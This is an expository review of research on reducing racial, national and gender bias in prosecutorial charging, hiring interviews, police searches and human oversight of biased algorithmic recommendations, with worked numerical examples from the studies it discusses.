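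Prosecutors see the full file before making the final decision, so race can still influence that decision. The district attorney of Yolo County, which piloted an earlier system, said in Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021) that staff did not seem to be changing their minds once they learned a suspect's race. We would expect this if blinding worked, but also if race had never affected their decisions, and research on racial bias in charging has had mixed results.

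A randomised trial should help to separate these possibilities. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) is a registered plan to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either ordinary or race-blind review. Prosecutors in the race-blind group would have to explain any change between their first and final decisions. The trial mainly tests whether blinding narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. The researchers calculated an 81% chance of detecting the effect if blinding removed nine-tenths of a gap of 2.75 percentage points, so they could easily miss a smaller improvement. In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that their randomised trial of race-blind charging had recently concluded, but they gave no results.

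The trial also measures whether prosecutors charge more people overall, because hiding race could narrow the racial gap without making anyone better off. A prosecutor who works where most suspects are Black may picture every anonymous suspect as Black and treat them all more harshly.

### Deleting the group label from an algorithm

Even if an employer deletes nationality from the data to make its ranking software fair, the software can still discriminate through proxies, as the police reports illustrate. It doesn't need to identify anyone's group to do so.

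Suppose that past recruiters invited 40% of natives and only 20% of equally qualified immigrants. The city has two neighbourhoods. The North has 80 immigrant applicants and 20 natives, and the South has 20 immigrants and 80 natives. Software that knows only where people live will learn these invitation rates:

- North: (80 × 20% + 20 × 40%) / 100 = 24%
- South: (20 × 20% + 80 × 40%) / 100 = 36%

It therefore ranks people from the South higher. The average predicted rate is 26.4% for immigrants (0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 36%) and 33.6% for natives (0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 36%). This 7.2-point gap is more than a third of the original 20-point gap, although the software never received anyone's nationality. Natives who live in the North are now ranked lower too. If the software also considers languages, schools and career gaps, it can reproduce more of the original gap, because several weak proxies together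 can predict a person's group quite well.

Deleting every proxy would also delete useful information. A language that an applicant speaks may reveal where they come from, but it may also be essential to the job. Restoring nationality does not guarantee fairness either. Software that knows an applicant's group could learn to give less weight to an immigrant's career gap, as the French recruiters did, but it could also learn to penalize the group directly, as past decisions did.

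Erasing nationality from all records also prevents an employer from calculating the gap between 26.4% and 33.6%, and so from finding out whether the ranking favours natives. The employer can instead hide nationality from the software and the recruiter while making it available to whoever checks their decisions.

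## Do fixed criteria, accountability and less discretion reduce bias?

An employer cannot hide applicants' identities in an in-person interview, and a police officer can see the person he is about to stop. Organisations can still restrict *discretion*, people's freedom to use their own judgement. They can fix the criteria in advance, make people explain their decisions, or rule out decisions based on weak evidence.

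### Redefining merit

Discretion lets people favour a group without misjudging anyone's qualifications. Suppose a recruiter scores two applicants honestly, and the native has the better education while the immigrant has more experience.

| | Education | Experience | Total if education counts for 70% | Total if experience counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Immigrant | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

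If she prefers natives, she can decide that education matters most when the native is better educated, and that experience matters most when the native is more experienced. Either weighting is defensible, and she may sincerely believe that she picked the better candidate. She loses this freedom if she has to set the weights before she sees either application.

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether people discriminate in this way. Participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The candidate was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants treated whichever qualifications the man had as more important for the job, but did not do the same for the woman. They did not think she was less tough or less educated than a man with the same description. Those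 who shifted their criteria considered themselves more objective.

In another of the experiments, some participants decided how much each criterion should count before seeing any applicants. Men tended to prefer the male applicant, but not when they had weighted the criteria first.

The original experiments were small, and the police chief result did not replicate. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), with a much larger sample and with Uhlmann on the team. This time men favoured the female candidate, and participants as a whole did not shift their criteria to favour either sex. Those who considered themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in the woman's favour. People who had taken part in similar studies were also more likely to favour women, so some participants may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look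 sexist.

Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment experiment, but they describe a large study by Charles Ebersole that tested commitment on a different subject. Parents and people who planned to have children assessed research on whether home care or day care is better for a child. They tended to reject a study's method when its results contradicted their beliefs. This tendency disappeared when they had to say which method was better before seeing any results. Although they were judging research rather than job applicants, the result supports the general idea that people find it harder to bend a standard they have already chosen.

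Committing to fixed criteria cannot help if the criteria are unfair. A fixed penalty for career gaps, for example, would be unfair if discrimination had caused many of the gaps. Under US federal law from 1986 to 2010, five grams of crack cocaine carried the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and most people convicted of federal crack offences were Black. A judge could apply that rule with perfect consistency and still produce a large racial disparity. Employers therefore need evidence that a criterion predicts job performance before committing to it.

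### How a structured interview works

A structured interview applies fixed criteria to a conversation. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, reviewed research on a list of 15 features that can make an interview more structured. An employer that used the main ones would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It analyses the job and lists the abilities it requires, such as planning and teamwork.
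2. It writes questions about each ability and asks every applicant the same ones. Some ask about the past ("Tell me about a time when two deadlines clashed") and others pose a hypothetical problem.
3. It writes an *anchored scale* for each question, which describes what a poor, an average and an excellent answer would contain. For the deadlines question, 1 might mean that the applicant simply missed one, and 7 that she warned the people affected and arranged help.
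4. Two trained interviewers take notes and score each answer separately.
5. The employer combines the scores by a rule it chose beforehand, such as a simple average.

In an ordinary interview, the recruiter might ask a native about his achievements and an immigrant about the gap in his CV, then form an overall impression of each. Asking both candidates the same questions gives her comparable information about them. The anchored scales and the averaging rule make it harder for her to excuse a weak answer from someone she likes.

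Few interviews have all 15 features. Interviews in the studies Levashina and colleagues examined had about six on average, so two employers can both claim to use structured interviews but run them quite differently.

### Do structured interviews narrow gaps?

The most widely cited evidence is a 1998 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth. As Levashina and colleagues report, interviewers rated Black applicants 0.25 standard deviations (SD) below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.26 SD below. The average gap was 0.32 SD in interviews with little structure and 0.23 SD in highly structured interviews.

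This is a correlation across studies. Employers that structured their interviews may also have hired for different jobs, trained their interviewers better or attracted different applicants. Even if structure did narrow the gap, about 70% of it remained, and some of that may reflect real differences between the applicants.

Levashina and colleagues then pooled studies of interviews that all had some structure. In 11 studies from before 1996, interviewers rated women and minorities 0.20 SD lower than other applicants. In ten later studies the gap was close to zero (−0.02 SD, slightly in favour of women, minorities and disabled people). The later interviews did not have significantly more structural features, so the amount of structure does not explain the change. Interviewers in the older studies more often waited until the end to rate applicants instead of scoring each answer as they heard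 it, which may have given general impressions more influence. But this too is a correlation across a small number of studies. Attitudes and hiring practices also changed over those decades.

McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010), in *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?*, studied one selection process in which a US government agency interviewed 19,931 applicants for professional jobs. Each applicant met two of 207 interviewers, who had two days of training. The interview lasted about an hour and had three parts, covering the applicant's experience, hypothetical problems and past behaviour. The interviewers rated 20 aspects of the answers on seven-point scales, and the agency averaged the ratings within each part.

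Applicants' race and sex had no effect on their ratings, and interviewers did not favour applicants of their own race or sex. The second result is more informative because the agency assigned interviewers at random. The Black applicants who met white interviewers should therefore have been as able, on average, as those who met Black interviewers. If interviewers had favoured their own group, the two sets of ratings would have differed. The lack of an overall gap is harder to interpret because nobody had an independent measure of the applicants' ability.

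The agency interviewed everyone in this structured way, so we do not know whether the same interviewers would have been biased in ordinary conversations. The study casts some doubt on whether interviewers must score each answer immediately. In the part with hypothetical problems, they gave their ratings only at the end, and there was still no gap.

In a more direct comparison, 386 business students watched videotaped interviews with either high or low structure and rated the applicants. The study was a *quasi-experiment*, which compares groups without fully random assignment. Students favoured applicants of their own race less when the interviews were highly structured. This supports the claim that structure reduces bias, although the students were not choosing people they would work with.

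In another laboratory study, Eugene Kutcher and Jennifer Bragger (2004) found that standardising interview questions reduced bias against overweight applicants, but that the bias disappeared only when interviewers also had to use a standard scoring method. An employer that gives recruiters a list of questions and then asks for their overall impression is probably leaving out the more important part, which is standard scoring.

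Recruiters can also regain discretion in practice. Levashina and colleagues note that interviewers do not always keep to the prescribed format. Even those who do may chat with applicants beforehand to put them at ease, and one study found that first impressions from this small talk predicted interview ratings and job offers. A recruiter who learns that an applicant went to her old school may score his answers more generously. Employers can limit or script the chat, but interviewers tend to like it and are more likely to ignore a rule they resent. Employers can record interviews to check whether interviewers follow the rules.

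### Comparing candidates side by side

Recruiters often assess applicants one at a time. To decide whether an applicant is good enough, a recruiter has to compare him with some expectation, which can come from a stereotype. If she sees two applicants together, she can judge each against the other.

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman asked participants to act as employers and choose people for a mathematical or verbal task. Participants knew each candidate's sex and past performance. Those who assessed one candidate at a time relied more on gender stereotypes about who is good at maths or language, while those who compared candidates side by side (*joint evaluation*) relied more on past performance.

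Each candidate in this experiment had a single score on the task they would perform, so it was obvious who was better. Real applicants usually have different strengths. In experiments by Norton and colleagues, the man and the woman also had different strengths, and people who compared them still tended to find reasons to choose the man. Joint evaluation probably works best when the recruiter has already fixed the criteria and can compare applicants on one criterion at a time.

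The layout of a candidate list can also influence choices. Merla and colleagues describe seven experiments from one article by Feng and colleagues (2020), in which people chose from lists of candidates. When the list divided candidates into social categories, people spread their choices more evenly across the categories. When it grouped the majority candidates together and listed minority candidates individually, people chose more minority candidates. Grouping the minority candidates instead had the opposite effect.

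These results are useful to an employer that wants a more diverse shortlist, but are weak evidence of fairer judgement. People who spread their choices across whatever categories they see are not necessarily paying more attention to merit. A software designer could also reduce the number of minority candidates chosen by using the same technique, perhaps without realising it.

### Making people explain their decisions

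An employer can leave recruiters free to choose but require them to justify their choices. Under *process accountability*, a recruiter must explain how she decided, for example by showing that she applied the same criteria to everyone. Under *outcome accountability*, she must justify the result, such as a list of 15 natives and 5 immigrants chosen from two equally qualified groups.

Accountability for outcomes and accountability for process both have drawbacks. A recruiter who answers only for outcomes can add five immigrants at random. One who must explain her process may write down reasons for a choice she has already made, and the experiments on shifting criteria suggest that people can do this without noticing. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they know before deciding that they will have to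 justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. Otherwise they tend to defend a decision they have already made or say what they think their audience wants to hear.

The best-known workplace evidence is Emilio Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015), which studied rewards for almost 9,000 employees of a large American company. At first, women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad received smaller performance-based rewards than US-born white men with the same performance scores, in the same job and under the same manager. The gap shrank after the company made these decisions more transparent and held managers accountable for them.

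This result is encouraging because it concerns real money, and because comparing people with the same manager and the same score rules out many explanations other than bias for the original gap. But the study covers one company before and after a change, with no similar company for comparison, so we cannot tell whether managers responded to something else that happened at the same time. The company also introduced accountability and transparency together, so we cannot tell which of them helped.

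The original gap also shows how easily discretion can undo a formal procedure. The company already scored employees' performance, but managers could still decide how much money to award for a given score. A recruiter who uses a structured interview can likewise bring in bias if she is allowed to overrule the final ranking because someone is not "the right fit". An employer can require written reasons for such exceptions and count how often they help each group.

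Announcing a commitment to merit does not replace such checks. In an experiment by Castilla and Benard (2010), people with managerial experience recommended bonuses for fictional employees. When the company's stated values emphasised merit, they gave a man a larger bonus than an equally good woman. This may be because people trust their first preferences more when they feel objective. That explanation now looks weaker, since Tierney and colleagues found that men who were made to feel objective rated female candidates more favourably.

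Accountability can also help some groups more than others. Merla and colleagues reviewed research on bias against older workers in which making evaluators accountable helped older men more than older women. An employer that checked only the average effect on older workers would have missed this difference.

### Fewer police searches on weak evidence

Police officers often choose whom to stop and search with very little information, and standards such as "reasonable suspicion" leave much to their judgement. Glaser (2024) argues in *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* that police forces should conduct fewer of these discretionary searches, because no training has reliably made officers less biased in them.

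Glaser and Amanda Charbonneau assess searches by their *hit rate*, the percentage that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If officers search Hispanic people on weaker suspicion than white people, a smaller share of the searches of Hispanic people should find anything. In 1999 the US Customs Service cut its list of reasons for searching a traveller from 43 to 6, keeping those most closely related to smuggling. The hit rates changed as follows:

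| | Black and white travellers | Hispanic travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 (43 criteria) | 6% | under 2% |
| 2000 (6 criteria) | 16% | 13% |

The number of searches fell by 75% while the overall hit rate quadrupled, so officers found contraband about as many times as before. If searches of Hispanic travellers also fell by 75%, then for every 1,000 Hispanic travellers officers had searched before, they now searched 250, and the number on whom they found nothing fell from more than 980 to about 218. The old system had written criteria, but with 43 to choose from, an officer could probably find one to fit almost anyone.

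The evidence from New York is less clear-cut. Police there recorded more than 685,000 stops in 2011, often for vague reasons such as "furtive movements". After a successful lawsuit and political pressure, they recorded fewer than 20,000 in 2015 and no longer used furtive movements as a reason. In 2011, frisks of white people were 1.4 times as likely to find contraband as frisks of Black people, and 1.8 times as likely to find a weapon. By 2015, these ratios had fallen to 1.1 and 1.05.

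The number of stops fell much further than hit rates rose, so the police must have found far less contraband overall. Crime still continued to fall. Glaser accepts that searches might deter some crime, but argues that any benefit has to outweigh the harm to the many people officers search without finding anything.

Comparing hit rates between groups can miss bias or wrongly suggest it. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Half of the white people they search have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, so 30% of those searches succeed. All the Black people they search have a 20% chance, so 20% succeed. The hit rates differ even though the officers applied the same standard to both groups. In the Customs and New York cases, the gaps narrowed sharply after the rules changed, which makes such differences in risk less likely to explain the whole pattern.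 But both are before-and-after comparisons, and the mix of people whom officers searched also changed.

Glaser and Charbonneau found a similar pattern in data from California's eight largest police agencies. When officers searched people because they were on probation or parole, which is largely the officer's choice, the white people searched were more likely than the Black or Latino people to have contraband. In searches that procedure requires, such as those during an arrest, the three groups were about equally likely to have it. But people on parole and people under arrest differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a change of policy.

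Reducing the number of searches also does not necessarily reduce the disparity. Black people are only about a quarter of New York City's population, but they made up about half of the people its police stopped in 2011 and 59% in the first half of 2019. Police now stop hundreds of thousands fewer Black New Yorkers each year, which is a major benefit, but their share of the stops has not fallen.

Limits on discretion can fail if officials reinterpret them. California now allows police to use lethal force only when it is "necessary", a stricter standard than the previous "reasonable". Glaser warns that courts may interpret "necessary" as what a reasonable officer would have thought necessary. A limit may also transfer discretion to someone else. A mandatory minimum sentence prevents a judge from giving a shorter one, but the prosecutor still decides whether to bring a charge that carries it.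 Merla and colleagues cite 2014 research that found American prosecutors were more likely to bring such charges against Black people. Anyone who restricts one decision therefore also needs to measure the disparity at the end of the whole process.

### Is the evidence better than that for training?

Merla and colleagues compared the two approaches in a review of 38 studies, intended mainly as a guide for courts and forensic experts. They counted an intervention's effect as strong if it clearly reduced bias across the whole sample, even if the reduction was small. Changes to the procedure had strong effects in 14 of 18 studies, compared with 7 of 18 for attempts to change the individual. The remaining two studies combined both approaches and had weaker results.

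The comparison favours procedures less clearly than these figures suggest. The seven experiments on arranging lists of candidates account for half of the 14 successes. At least two more come from experiments in which people had to shortlist six candidates instead of three. This put more women on the shortlist but did not change who was finally selected. That leaves at most five successes, including the original commitment experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen.

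Some of these five are more persuasive. In a study by David Quinn, a detailed marking scheme eliminated a racial gap that appeared when teachers graded more subjectively. In a maternity study by Rebecca Hamm and colleagues, a standard protocol set out what clinicians should do at defined points in labour. Caesarean rates among Black patients fell and their babies' health improved, with no harm to other patients. The protocol was the only procedural change in the review to have a strong effect on professionals doing their real work.

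There is even less direct evidence for courts and the police. Only five of the 38 studies concerned criminal justice, and all five tried to change individuals. Instructions and videos about implicit bias got mock jurors to discuss it more but did not reduce disparities in their verdicts. They sometimes led jurors to overcorrect, for example by mistaking justified scepticism about evidence for prejudice. Merla and colleagues suggest that judges should commit to the legally relevant criteria before they see who is involved. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on results from hiring, schools and hospitals.

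Researchers have tested training under more realistic conditions than structured decisions, and the results are mostly disappointing. The large New York police trial, for example, found no significant effect on racial disparities. The evidence for structured decisions is more favourable, but it comes mainly from simulations, correlations across studies and organisations that changed several things at once. No comparably large trial has randomly assigned some of an employer's departments to use structured interviews and compared their hires with those of the other departments.

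Employers still have good reason to try structured decisions first. Fixing the weights or scoring each answer takes minutes and does not depend on recruiters remembering a course they took months ago. An employer could also test whether the new procedure works by introducing it to departments in random order, as New York did with its police training.

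## Do people correct a biased algorithm in experiments?

Employers can also structure a decision by having software recommend applicants before a recruiter reads their files. If the recommendations are biased, the recruiter may correct the bias, pass it on, or add a bias of her own. Researchers have tested this by giving some people advice with a known bias and comparing their choices with those of people who had no advice.

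### A simple model of following advice

How far a person passes on a bias depends on how much weight she gives the advice:

final selection rate = f × the algorithm's rate + (1 − f) × the person's unaided rate

Here f is the weight she gives the advice, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she always follows it). The formula is adapted from one for risk predictions in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

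In the earlier example, the software's top 20 contained 12 natives, or 60%, although natives and immigrants were equally qualified. The model gives these shares of natives among the people the recruiter invites:

| Natives she would choose unaided | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no preference) | 50% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 70% (prefers natives) | 70% | 65% | 62% | 60% |

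A fair recruiter reduces the software's bias, but she can remove it completely only by ignoring the software, including any useful information it provides. A recruiter who is more biased than the software makes the result less fair than the software would alone, and her choices become fairer the more she relies on it. We therefore cannot tell whether people should follow advice less unless we know how they would decide alone.

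The model describes averages. A weight of 0.8 could mean that every recruiter relies heavily on the advice, or that four in five follow it completely and the rest ignore it. In the model, people also give good and bad recommendations the same weight. An ideal overseer would follow the good ones and reject the biased ones, but she can do that only if she can tell them apart.

### Screening CVs with biased advice

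Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people pass on racial bias when they screen job applicants. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed 1,526 decisions by the 528 who provided usable data. The jobs were either high-status, such as construction manager, or low-status, such as housekeeper.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other people had rated these four men's work histories as about equally good. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him, so each remaining decision favoured one group by two to one. All the applicants were men, and their names and memberships of student or cultural associations indicated their race.

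Participants made their first decision without advice. They then made three more with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made one set of recommendations neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The severely biased set included both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models ranked white applicants highly in a simulation. Some participants saw advice that matched common racial stereotypes and others saw the reverse.

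These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75.0% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25.0% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9.3% |

Without advice, participants favoured neither group. With biased advice, they mostly reproduced the bias, whichever group it favoured. Applying the model to the severely pro-white advice gives

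0.904 = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.493, so f = 0.411 / 0.507 ≈ 0.81.

The severely pro-non-white advice also gives an f of 0.81. This calculation is illustrative, and Wilson and colleagues do not report it. With moderate bias, participants' choices were so close to the advice that f is about 1. Participants therefore resisted severe bias slightly more than moderate bias, but severe bias still shifted their choices much further.

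The 90.4% figure is the share of decisions in which most of the applicants chosen were white, not the share of chosen applicants who were white. Since participants always chose three of the four qualified applicants, the figure means each white applicant had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white applicant about 55%. Without advice, every applicant's chance was about 75%.

Participants had little opportunity to discover the bias. Each saw severely biased advice only once, and software that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would pick both white ones one time in six. Participants also had no better candidate to choose instead, because the four were equally good. The experiment is strong evidence that people pass on a bias they cannot easily see, but weaker evidence of what they would do after seeing ten all-white shortlists.

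The advice influenced even participants who said afterwards that it was poor. When it severely favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants than when they had no advice. Participants who considered the advice unimportant moved only about 4 points towards severely biased advice that matched racial stereotypes, but about 49 points towards severely biased advice that contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find a familiar bias easier to spot. The analysis was exploratory, so this explanation needs a separate test. Employers should not assume that sceptical recruiters will be unaffected by the software's advice.

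Participants' IAT scores, their stated beliefs about race and their hiring experience did not help predict their choices, although taking the IAT before screening may have made those choices less stereotyped.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Professionals paid for good choices behaved quite differently in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

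The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Human resources staff "hired" applicants for the adding task, and bankers lent applicants money. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, after seeing each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

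The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first received no advice. The second saw grades from a "fair" system that did not use sex or nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this system could lead them to discriminate.

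The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was far higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they would have chosen that applicant half the time without the advice, the weight on the advice was (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.1, compared with 0.81 in the American experiment.

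Two public summaries of this experiment are compatible, although they seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), from the unit that ran the project, says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), says they were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. The 55% figure fits the first summary because it is close to what a coin toss would produce, and the second because it was about the same for both systems.

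The advice still affected who benefited. Without it, professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they were biased against both women and Italians.

Even a system with little influence can reverse a weak preference. Suppose professionals on their own choose the woman in 52% of mixed pairs, while the generic system recommends her in 20%. If the system's recommendations have a weight of f = 0.1, professionals will choose her in 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 52% = 48.8% of pairs, which turns her slight advantage into a slight disadvantage.

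The same model fits the result for the fair system less well. If that system recommended women half the time, the 52% should have fallen only to 51.8%. The professionals also read that the fair system treated sex as irrelevant, and that may have influenced them more than the grades did. Part of the change may also have been chance.

Ignoring the advice seems to have cost the professionals money. Without software, the human resources staff chose people who had done 59 sums on average, slightly below the average of 61 for all applicants. With either system, they chose people who had done about 60. If they had followed the generic system's advice, that average would have been 65, and with the fair system's advice it would have been 61. But the researchers did not test the software on a separate set of applicants, so these figures may exaggerate its advantage.

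*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a conference paper on the same experiment, attributes the result to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, but it does not prevent discrimination, because people who ignore a discriminatory system will also ignore a fair one and decide according to their own preferences.

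### Adding bias to a neutral score

People can also introduce bias through the way they use advice. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online participants each read descriptions of 25 real criminal defendants awaiting trial and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss the trial or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw a risk score from software that did not use race and was about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

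Green and Chen measured how much weight people gave the score by comparing estimates for the same defendant from people who saw the score and people who didn't. For example, if people who didn't see the score estimated a 30% risk, people who saw it estimated 42%, and the score was 50%, the weight would be (42 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.6. The average weight in the study was 0.61.

Participants were more willing to raise their estimates toward the risk score when the defendant was Black. When the score was higher than their own estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, the weight was about 0.6 for both groups.

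The practical effect was small. If people would estimate a 30% risk for two defendants without the score, and the score for both is 40%, these weights produce estimates of 36.8% for the Black defendant and 35.4% for the white one. In the experiment, higher scores raised estimates by 7.5 points on average for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076), but it was significant in an analysis of the individual predictions. Even a small difference could matter to a defendant whose estimated risk is close to the level at which a judge would refuse release.

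Participants who saw the score also estimated a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%). They seem to have reacted to details such as earlier convictions, and the Black defendants had more of these on average. The score already reflected these details, so participants were probably counting them twice. Someone with no racial prejudice could make this mistake, but it would still raise the estimated risk for Black defendants.

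People who cannot tell whether a score is fair will struggle to correct it. Green and Chen found that participants' ratings of the score's fairness were unrelated to its false alarms for the Black and white defendants they had seen. Each participant saw only 25 defendants, too few to reveal a pattern of errors. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were no better, and the more confident people were in their own predictions, the less accurate those predictions were.

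The score made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. Participants who didn't see the score wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none. That rate was 14.8% for participants who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

Advice can also change what people consider important. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) studied 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided whether to release defendants. Seeing a risk score made these participants more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The weighting model does not capture this effect, because people can estimate the same risk as before but become less willing to accept it.

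### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The difference between 0.68 and 0.54 resembles *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes. Selective adherence can produce discrimination even if the advice is fair. Suppose software wrongly recommends rejecting 20 good native candidates and 20 good immigrant candidates. If the recruiter follows the advice for 10 of the natives and 16 of the immigrants, she wrongly rejects six more immigrants than natives, even though the software recommended rejecting the same number of each.

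Researchers have tested this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants did not generally defer to the algorithm, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference, so the problem may have more to do with advice in general than with software.

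The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which would fit the evidence that publicity can reduce bias. But civil servants may also differ from other people, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. The experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

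Selective adherence is easy to confuse with simple agreement. A recruiter who never looks at the software's recommendations and chooses natives 70% of the time will agree with 70% of the recommendations that favor natives and only 30% of those that favor immigrants. She appears to follow the advice selectively, but it has no effect on her choices. Researchers can tell the two apart only by finding out what people would have chosen without advice.

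The European experiment included such a comparison. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic system more often when it matched their preferences. Yet their preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair system, the generic system and no system, so there is no sign that the advice made those preferences more influential.

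### The same screen with different software

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, tested whether the type of software matters when everything else on the screen stays the same. Online participants read eight short biographies without names, four of people in one occupation and four of people in a similar one, such as surgeons and physicians. They had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.

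Some participants received no advice. Others saw recommendations from a simple program that relied on the words in each biography, from a neural network, or from a program that picked at random. Nobody saw an explanation or learned which program the recommendations came from. The researchers measured gender bias as the percentage of women correctly picked minus the percentage of men correctly picked, so a positive number means bias in favour of women.

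| | Software alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Paralegals** (people alone: +9) | | |
| Word-based program | +23 | +15 |
| Neural network | +11 | +3 |
| Random picks | +3 | +7 |
| **Surgeons** (people alone: −6) | | |
| Word-based program | −16 | −16 |
| Neural network | −7 | −3 |
| Random picks | −4 | −13 |

The weighting model fits the word-based program's paralegal result fairly well. People picked 60% of the right biographies alone, the program picked 78%, and people using it picked 70%, which implies that they gave the program a weight of about 0.56. With that weight, the model predicts a bias of 0.56 × 23 + 0.44 × 9 ≈ 17 points, close to the 15 observed. For surgeons, the same method gives a weight of 0.62 and predicts a bias of −12, but people using the program reached −16, so they seem to have absorbed all of its bias but only part of its accuracy.

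People using the neural network showed no significant gender bias in any of the six occupations. Peng and colleagues conclude that one kind of software reduced people's bias while another induced it. But the random picks for surgeons were not significantly biased, and people who saw them still favoured men by 13 points. For teachers, people alone favoured women by 10 points, and random advice reduced this to 3, about as much as the neural network did. Some of the differences between programs may therefore be noise, or a reaction to receiving any advice at all.

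The evidence that people relied more on the word-based program is stronger. When it was wrong about surgeons, they agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the neural network and 56% for random picks. The researchers suggest that recommendations based on familiar words look more sensible. If so, people may accept more mistakes from software that seems easy to understand, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

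### Why the results differ

The four experiments imply that people gave the advice very different weights. Researchers reported this weight directly only for risk scores. The other figures come from applying the model to the experiments' published averages, so the weights are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Task | Form of the advice | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Choose three of five applicants | Recommended or not | 0.8 (severe bias, high-status jobs) |
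| Green and Chen | Estimate a defendant's risk | A percentage | 0.6 |
| Peng and colleagues | Match biographies to an occupation | Recommended or not | 0.4–0.6 (word-based), 0.2–0.4 (neural network) |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Choose between two applicants | A grade for each characteristic and overall | 0.1 |

The European and American experiments differed in their tasks as well as their participants, so their results don't establish that professionals resist advice and the public does not. The European professionals had stated which characteristics they preferred before seeing any applicants, and they could apply those preferences to six simple facts about each person. The American participants had to read five CVs in four minutes and choose among equally qualified people, so the recommendation was an easy way to break a tie. Advice probably has the most influence when people have little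 else to base a decision on. A recruiter may therefore ignore the software's advice about very strong or very weak applicants and follow it for the many in between, where bias is hardest to detect.

The strength and direction of the bias also matter. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias a little. The paper also cites a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people received advice that favoured either German or Turkish applicants. Those who noticed the bias relied on the advice less. If noticing bias helps people resist it, a moderately biased system could be harder to oversee than a blatantly biased one. A recruiter who would question a shortlist with no immigrants might accept one with 8 immigrants and 12 natives.

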